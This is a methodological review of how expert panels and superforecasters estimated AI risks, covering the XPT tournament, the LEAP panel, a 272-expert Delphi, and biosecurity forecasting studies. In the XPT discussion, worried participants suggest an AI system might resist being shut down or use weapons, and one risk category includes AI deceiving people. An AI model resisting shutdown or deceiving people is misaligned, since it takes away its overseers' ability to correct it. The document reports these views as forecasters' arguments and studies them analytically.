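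Drop-out may distort the result further. A reader of the XPT's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Organisers can detect some of this distortion by asking everyone they invite, including those who decline, one short question about the risk and comparing the answers.

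### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most of the evidence on how well panels forecast AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT. Its studies are all structured elicitations, but not all are classic Delphi studies. In the XPT, participants revised their forecasts over several stages but also argued in teams, and some of the institute's other studies are surveys without repeated rounds. By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi with 272 experts.

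The XPT ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them with a team from their own group and could revise them. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. The merged teams debated the questions, and each member submitted individual forecasts again.

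The organisers could not check forecasts for 2100 in time to reward the forecasters, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Besides giving their own forecasts, participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. Participants could also win prizes for well-argued explanations.

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

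| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times as high. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their estimate for an AI catastrophe. Even so, when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

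The teams' written arguments were mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill so many people. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that humans would defend themselves. The more worried participants replied that an AI system could use biological or nuclear weapons, might try to stop people from shutting it down, and would have to succeed only once.

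Disagreement about timing explains only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens once such systems exist. However, fewer than 25 experts answered these questions, and the wording differed slightly from that of the original questions.

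### Why debate changed so little

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to persuade. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the hope behind the design, which was that the two groups would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction and converge on good forecasts.

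Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were patiently weighing the evidence, but less so if they were trying to confirm what they already believed, on questions too distant for events to prove them wrong soon. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried others would be.

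Some participants later gave more ordinary explanations. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time they had forgotten the details. They also felt no connection with their team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another thought people were making less effort by the time the two groups met, and wondered whether strong team identities had made them stubborn. Anonymity may also have made good arguments easier to ignore.

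### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The clearest finding in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is that both groups underestimated progress in AI. Four of the questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects; QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each question.

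| Milestone | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. However, the four questions are about the same technology, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. A single mistake about the pace of progress would throw off all four forecasts.

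The experts' lead on these questions may not reflect a better understanding of AI either. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. If experts tend to expect fast technological change in general, that would make their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

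Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend line. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend line. An organiser who wants to know whether a panel forecasts better than the trend line should therefore draw the line first and score it alongside the panel.

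### Looking for questions that would settle the disagreement

The outcomes of the tournament's near-term questions also could not show which side was right about extinction, because participants who disagreed about extinction often agreed about the next few years. Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The "concerned" group, all subject experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

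The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of some event happening by 2030 at 10%. The participant would raise the estimate of catastrophe to 38% if the event happened and lower it to 18% if it didn't. These estimates are consistent, since 0.1 × 38 + 0.9 × 18 = 20. The expected size of the change is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 percentage points. A question is a good crux if the expected change is large and the answer would bring the two sides closer together.

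Neither group moved far towards the other during the project. The participants estimated that resolving one of the best cruxes would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one. Much of the dispute therefore cannot be settled by 2030 with questions of this kind, and a panel that includes both camps should expect to report two answers.

### The biological-risk study

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* examined whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help people cause an epidemic. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The organisers recruited the experts from leading molecular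 biology laboratories, a professional research consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks, and 59% of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The organisers then asked what the risk would be if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix problems in laboratory experiments. On that assumption, the median rose to 1.5%. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

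Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it. Most forecasts were therefore wrong by at least five years, about a capability that the panel thought would make the risk five times higher.

The panel's estimate for 2028 is not necessarily 1.5% now. Panellists who learn that a model has passed the test so early could decide either that the world is more dangerous than they thought or that the test is a worse guide to danger than they thought. Organisers can find out which only by asking the panel again after a model has passed.

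The panel also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies took measures against users who try to get round a model's restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

A later trial measured how much language models helped novices in a real laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use mid-2025 language models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three tasks,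 compared with 5.2% of the group with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Nearly all the forecasters had expected higher rates. The superforecasters' median predictions were 8% without AI and 16% with it, and the virologists' were 30% and 40%. Even without AI, the virologists overestimated the beginners' rate more than fourfold, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is at first. With samples this small, the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

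The two panels came from the same field but erred in opposite directions. The first underestimated how well models would do on a written test, and the second overestimated how much practical help they would give beginners. It would therefore be too simple to correct the next panel's numbers by assuming that experts underestimate AI. The trial does not settle how much help today's models give, since they are far more capable than those of mid-2025.

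Learning the result changed estimates of the epidemic risk only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The studies described so far each captured opinion over a few months at most. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, about once a month. Most of these surveys, called waves, cover a new subject. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes Wave 8, the first to return to an earlier question.

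The panel's early forecasts show how widely experts disagree. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which 277 experts answered in August and September that year, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved when the panel answered. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%. Across the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. A single deadline such as 2040 doesn't show when panellists expect the event, so organisers who care about timing should ask about several dates.

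LEAP has also shown that a question can easily mislead the people who analyse the answers. To measure the general pace of progress, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would describe that pace in 2030. A forecast of what other people will say differs from the probability that it will be true. After readers criticised how the institute had presented the answers, it corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

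Wave 9, held in May and June 2026, covered major risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results. For one question, panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave it a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives a chance of about 15% by then. Panellists mostly expected the event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

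The institute asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimates of an AI-related catastrophe were as follows.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
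| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. Experts also predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, would reach $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress.

The panel's median forecast was also a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, soon after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. The organisers were right to keep to their wording, but a precise question can exclude events that matter to its readers, and a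 policymaker who wanted to know whether governments would intervene might well have counted the order.

### Does short-range skill carry over to catastrophe?

Superforecasters have a better record than most people, so it seems natural to trust their lower estimates of catastrophe. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the XPT's forecasts as the gold standard for biological catastrophes, partly because many participants had forecast well on other questions.

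The scores from the XPT give little support to this inference. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Giving more weight to the more accurate forecasters, as Cooke's model does, would therefore probably have changed the estimates of catastrophe very little. Superforecasters also did worse than the experts on the AI benchmarks, the questions closest to the subject in dispute. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

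Defenders of superforecasters can reply that 38 questions are too few to detect a modest link, especially among people of similar skill. They can also point to reciprocal scoring, since Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well at it also tend to make accurate short-range forecasts. In the XPT, these people gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole.

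However, that top fifth was five people. Superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. A good short-range record is a reason to believe that someone handles probabilities sensibly and to want them on the panel, but it is weak evidence that their forecast for 2100 is closer to the truth than an expert's.

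### Do experts' higher estimates show bias?

People who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers and to volunteer for a tournament about them, and the XPT's recruitment probably strengthened this effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This looks more like a general disposition to expect disaster than knowledge of a particular technology. Karger and colleagues also found overestimates of other people's worry, which also suggest such a disposition.

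But another possible explanation for the same facts is that some people fear AI because they have studied it, and that people who understand how institutions fail reasonably worry about several threats at once. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates of those risks. This could be because thinking about the subject reveals real dangers, or because worried people think about it more. Superforecasters are also a selected group, since they earned their title on questions where dramatic change was rare.

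LEAP's results make it harder to dismiss the experts' forecasts. Its organisers chose experts for their prominence, and those experts put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid, close to the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave without assuming any particular pace. If progress is slow, they put it at 2%, about the same as the XPT's superforecasters did. Beliefs about the pace of AI may therefore explain more of the disagreement than temperament does, although answers to the XPT's own follow-up questions suggested otherwise. On the smaller harm event, superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts. A high estimate is therefore not in itself a sign of bias. To test for bias, organisers would have to compare volunteers with experts drawn at random from the same field, or check whether the worried experts' near-term forecasts of actual harm are regularly too high.

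The form of the question may matter more than who answers it. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw examples of unlikely events expressed as odds gave much lower estimates. An employee of the institute thought the question's form would affect tournament participants less, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but the organisers had not tested this. Until someone tests it, the difference between two groups who answered the same question is more informative than either group's percentage.

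## Ranking AI risks and policies with a large panel

A panel that compares many risks has to rate them all on one scale, so the scale's wording affects every percentage. One example is the Delphi study of 272 experts that Noetel's team ran from September to November 2025 and published in June 2026. The researchers came from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the University of Queensland in Australia. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

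### Who was on the panel

The organisers emailed experts from their own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks, and published a form on which people could nominate themselves. They could track responses only for the emails and the suggested colleagues, where 163 of 826 invitations led to completed surveys, a response rate of 20%. The other 109 experts, 40% of the panel, apparently came through the networks or the form, and nobody knows how many more people saw the form but did not fill it in. Noetel's team acknowledges that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried about AI than their field as a whole.

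Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Most of those who gave their region were from North America or Europe. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company (a developer of the most advanced models). Of the panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, whereas about half of the XPT's experts dropped out. Many panellists are also among the paper's 188 authors, which may have encouraged them to stay.

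### What the panellists rated

The 24 risks came from an earlier project that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published lists into 24 types, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so as many as 163 people rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm. The ratings therefore come from people who know each subject, but each risk in effect had its own panel. If environmental specialists are gloomier than transparency specialists, environmental harm will rank higher for that reason alone.

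For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030. The organisers defined the levels for ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
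| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Spreading points over the levels lets panellists express uncertainty that a single rating would hide. The analysts can calculate a mean severity by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results. An expert who puts 60% on level 3, 30% on level 4 and 10% on level 5 has a mean of 3.5. Another who spreads the points across levels 1 to 5 as 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% has the same mean, but thinks a level 5 catastrophe is three times as likely.

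Panellists did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The organisers kept the second description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of national income, would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that, as a result, one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another strict licensing.

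Between rounds, panellists saw histograms of the ratings, the other experts' comments without names, and a summary of the comments written by a language model. They could check the summary against the comments, and one panellist quoted its line about AI lacking true goals and argued against that claim. The survey also filled in each person's earlier answers, which saves time but makes leaving an answer unchanged the easiest option.

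### What the panel concluded

Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity.

| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
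| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Under 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what AI systems can do, such as deceive people or design weapons, whether by misuse or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers only the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

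The intervals show how much the mean might change with a different set of similar experts. They don't measure uncertainty about the future or correct for a panel that is too worried or too relaxed. Even so, they are wide enough to make the order within the top five unreliable, and the interval for false information extends below 10%. Mean severity is also a poor guide to the worst cases. False information scores almost as high as dangerous capabilities, but its probability of catastrophe is little more than half as large.

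Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The probability of catastrophe remained above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. It stayed at 5% or higher for all 24 risks.

Estimates fell most for risks that had started high. Noetel's team suggests that experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that a high number has more room to fall. The study's design cannot separate these explanations. One panellist noticed that the shift between scenarios tended to be a round number, such as five or ten points, and wondered how much of it was cognitive bias. Someone who has just entered 20% for a world without new measures may feel obliged to enter a lower number for a world with them, whatever the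 measures are.

All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that most concerned them, including risks outside their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. The severity scale may not measure something the experts care about, or they may worry more about risks they know less well.

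### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk, and how responsible each actor is for dealing with it. Panellists rated AI users and members of the public affected by AI as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and companies that supply computing power and data as among the least vulnerable. They gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, national security and finance as the most exposed of 14 sectors.

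Noetel's team defined consensus on these five-point ratings by two conditions. At least 90% of ratings had to be within one point of the median, and a minimum share had to equal the median. That minimum is over 60% in the methods section and over 50% in the supplement, while the chart captions mention only the 90% condition. For example, if 55 of 100 people choose the median of 4, another 38 choose 3 or 5, and seven choose 1 or 2, the panel has reached consensus under the 50% version but not under the 60% one.

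The panel reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of actor and risk with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference may come from the rule for consensus. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half the panel chose 5, which almost automatically meets the 50% condition, while a median of 3 doesn't require half the panel to choose 3. The 90% condition is easier to meet around a 3, because "within one point" covers three possible answers there but only two around a 5. If the team used only the 90% condition, as the captions suggest, the panel really did agree more at the extremes.

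Much of the disagreement about responsibility was about what the word meant. One panellist rated governance actors as minimally responsible for fraud, reasoning that judges are not responsible for the crimes they try. Another thought users should bear more responsibility than developers, arguing that a knife maker held liable for stabbings would end up selling blunt knives. The study's definition combined who should act, who can act, and who contributes to the harm, so two people could agree on all three and still give different ratings because they weighted them differently.

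MIT's project website, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attributes several policy implications to the experts, including that voluntary action by developers needs to be backed by rules and enforcement. Some panellists argued for this in their comments, but the questionnaire did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost, so the recommendation is mainly the researchers' inference from the ratings.

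### What counts as a catastrophe

A risk falls in the top category if it would cause a million deaths, a $100 billion loss, or the global collapse of democracy or privacy, for which the scale sets no numerical threshold. Two experts who both answer 20% may therefore have pictured quite different futures.

The financial threshold is the easiest to reach. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even though this could happen in a future that is good for society overall. Some comments also refer to a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, evidently $100 billion divided by the study's five years. One commenter on fraud believed that AI-enabled scams had already passed that level. Anyone who read the scale this way could expect a "catastrophe" if present conditions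 simply continued, while someone who imagined a single $100 billion shock would have had good reason to give a much lower figure.

The threshold would have been even lower without a pilot test, in which six experts completed the survey while thinking aloud. The organisers had planned to set it at $10 billion, but the pilot experts found this too low, and damage from some risks already exceeded it every year. Raising it to $100 billion left a gap, because "severe" losses still ended at $10 billion. A panellist asked which category to choose for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, but the scale has none. The organisers had decided against a sixth level because they thought it would make the task harder without adding much precision.

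The panellists also did not agree on what to compare AI's harm with. One asked whether to count all the harm in which AI plays a part or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. In a comment on Slattery's announcement of the study, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo similarly asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they would not change much, AI may have become associated with the risks because people are building it into almost everything, without having increased them. The question is especially relevant to environmental harm, which one panellist described as already severe without AI.

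Noetel's team concedes much of this. The researchers write that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They argue that comparing 24 risks requires a common scale, and say they adapted the best one they could find. They describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. This description is fair, but it weakens the headline about 18 of 24 risks, which depends on that line. It also weakens comparisons with safety standards, such as MIT Sloan's statement that the risks are far above standard tolerability thresholds, because such comparisons take the percentages at face value.

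### Why the probabilities cannot be added up

A reader who sees 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe may conclude that some catastrophe is nearly certain. Adding the figures gives at least 180%, which is impossible. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%

However, the risks are not independent. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers could cause either kind of harm. If every catastrophe on the list were the same event, the combined probability would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The panel's answers are consistent with any combined probability from 21.5% to near certainty. Noetel's team did not ask for a joint probability and warns readers against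 inferring a high one.

In the University of Queensland (2026) press release, Noetel summarised the result as at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next five years. This is correct as a lower limit, but the panel did not estimate the probability for AI as a whole, and its figures together imply a minimum more than twice as high. Organisers have to ask a separate question to get the overall probability.

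### Why tournament forecasts are so much lower

The AI experts in the XPT put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01%. Noetel's team attributes at least part of the gap to the XPT's definition of a catastrophe. An event had to kill more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, and financial loss alone did not qualify, however large.

The XPT figures are medians, whereas Noetel's team reports means, and the two can differ widely. If 70% of the experts said 5% and the other 30% said 60%, the mean would be 21.5% but the median only 5%. The panel's answers may not have been split this way, but the researchers write that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe. They differed more on risks without historical base rates, such as dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. Both are in the top five, so the mean hides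 more disagreement on some of the risks readers are most likely to look at. The data are public, and anyone comparing the two studies could start by calculating the medians.

LEAP provides a closer comparison. Its experts' answers imply a chance of about 15% by 2031 that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Noetel's panel gave higher probabilities to several individual risks, even though a million deaths is a far higher bar than 50. Stricter thresholds in other studies therefore can't explain the whole difference. LEAP asked about a single event, while Noetel's panellists could also count losses that build up over years and harms that have no price. The panellists may also have been more worried. Noetel's team notes that it chose specialists with no record of accurate forecasting and asked them about the risks they had made their careers studying.

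In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham that the team was not predicting that these things would happen, but identifying "the things that experts think are worth paying attention to now". The study is better evidence of which risks deserve attention than of any single percentage, because the order of the risks would stay the same if all the raters exaggerated equally. But the scale does not suit all risks equally, since it is easier to imagine a cyberattack crossing a financial threshold than a slow loss of autonomy doing so. A regulator could reasonably use the list to decide what to examine first, but should not conclude much from a difference of two or three places.

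### A Delphi that did not reach consensus

Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, had hoped that a panel would agree on which ethical problems of AI matter most and what to do about them. They invited 231 people from a list of 1,200 experts and ran three rounds between October 2019 and October 2020, receiving 41, 26 and 43 usable responses.

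The first round was open, as in the classical method. Experts named problems and ways of dealing with them. The problems they named most often were lack of transparency, lack of privacy, and bias. In the second round, they rated 52 possible measures from 1 to 5 for desirability, feasibility and probability. In the third, they each chose up to three priorities from the 15 measures with the highest average scores. Systematic methods for testing AI systems received the most votes, 16 of 117. Supporters of this measure disagreed on who should develop the tests, with suggestions such as "global experts", "Europe" and "industries".

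No legislation reached the top 15, and several legal measures were in the bottom 15. This surprised the researchers, since parliaments were debating AI laws at the time. They suggest that "AI" is too broad a term for a useful discussion, and that the problems and remedies are too closely connected to rank separately.

A simpler explanation for the missing laws is that the scoring averaged desirability with feasibility and probability, which lowered the rank of measures that experts wanted but did not expect. For example, a law that scored 5 for desirability, 3 for feasibility and 2 for probability would average 3.3, while a code of conduct that scored 3.5, 4 and 4.5 would average 4.0. Experts tended to give high probability scores to measures that already existed, such as ethical codes and expert groups. The third round offered only the top 15 measures, so nobody could vote for a law. Such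 a sharp cut-off was also unjustified, because many measures' scores differed by less than the margin of error.

The design made convergence unlikely as well. Each round had a new task, so panellists could not revise a rating after seeing the others' reasons. The university's ethics committee required fully anonymous data, so the researchers could not tell whether the 43 people in the last round included the 26 from the one before. The study shows that experts had different priorities, but not whether they would have kept them after properly debating them.

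### Desirable policies that experts do not expect

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a policy Delphi to study how the European Union (EU) should govern AI, and did not seek consensus. They invited 203 experts in spring 2024. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both, for a total of 29. The researchers used the first round to choose more specific questions for the second, rather than asking panellists to revise their answers, and let new people join.

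Panellists rated eight statements from 1 to 5, scoring separately how desirable and how probable each one was. The table gives the mean ratings for six of the statements.

| Statement | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global governance of AI exists by 2030 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| The EU sets up new forms of citizen participation | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Public infrastructure and open-source AI are central to the EU's success | 4.0 | 3.1 |
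| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Governments severely restrict ever larger models on safety grounds | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.7 | 4.2 |

The panellists doubted that most of the policies they wanted would happen, but they did expect what they wanted least. If the researchers had averaged the two ratings, as Stahl and colleagues did, global governance would have scored 3.65 and this contrast would have been lost.

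In the second round, 84% of the panel said it was important to give the EU's AI rules enough money and staff, the highest share for any way of keeping the rules up to date. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, came last. Four in five opposed continuing to rely on industry to regulate itself. However, the panel included only two people from industry in the first round and one in the second, which the researchers acknowledge may have increased its faith in regulation.

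Panellists' answers also depended on the form of the question. They rated citizen participation among the most desirable ideas when they considered it alone, but placed it last when they had to rank it against four other priorities, such as safety tests for advanced models. Organisers who want to know what trade-offs people would make have to ask them to choose between options. It will also be impossible to calculate a Brier score for the probability ratings in 2030, because a mean of 2.9 on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" does not correspond to any percentage.

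### When disagreement is the useful result

Disagreement among panellists can be more useful than an agreed number, provided that the organisers find out why the panellists disagree. If they understood a word differently, as with "responsible", the disagreement reveals a flaw in the question.

Some of the experts' disagreements are about facts. Noetel's team counts disputes about vulnerability among these, because evidence could show who is exposed to a given risk. Such disagreements show which research is worth funding. If nobody can get the evidence in time, as with unprecedented catastrophes, decision-makers can look for measures that make sense on both views. For example, it makes sense for a hospital to back up its records whether the chance of a crippling cyberattack is 2% or 20%.

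Disputes about responsibility are largely about values, so more data will not settle them. Suppose a company asks a panel whether the company or the AI's developer should pay if the company's AI email system leaks customers' details, and the panel splits evenly. Another round might produce a bare majority, but that would not make the majority right. The company has learned from the split that it can't rely on a shared understanding and should settle the matter in its contract with the developer.

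Organisers who expect this kind of result should keep a code for each panellist, so that they can see whether the same people disagree on several questions and whether they come from the same profession. They should also recruit enough people from each side. Ojanen and colleagues had only three industry members across both rounds, so they could not tell how typical those three were of industry as a whole.

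Experts may want a policy but rate it unlikely, either because it is impossible or because nobody with influence has yet tried to bring it about. The low rating alone does not show whether there is reason to drop the policy or to work on it. Asking panellists what would have to change for the policy to become likely, and who could change it, would help to distinguish the two cases.

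## Estimating the probabilities in a model of AI-enabled cybercrime

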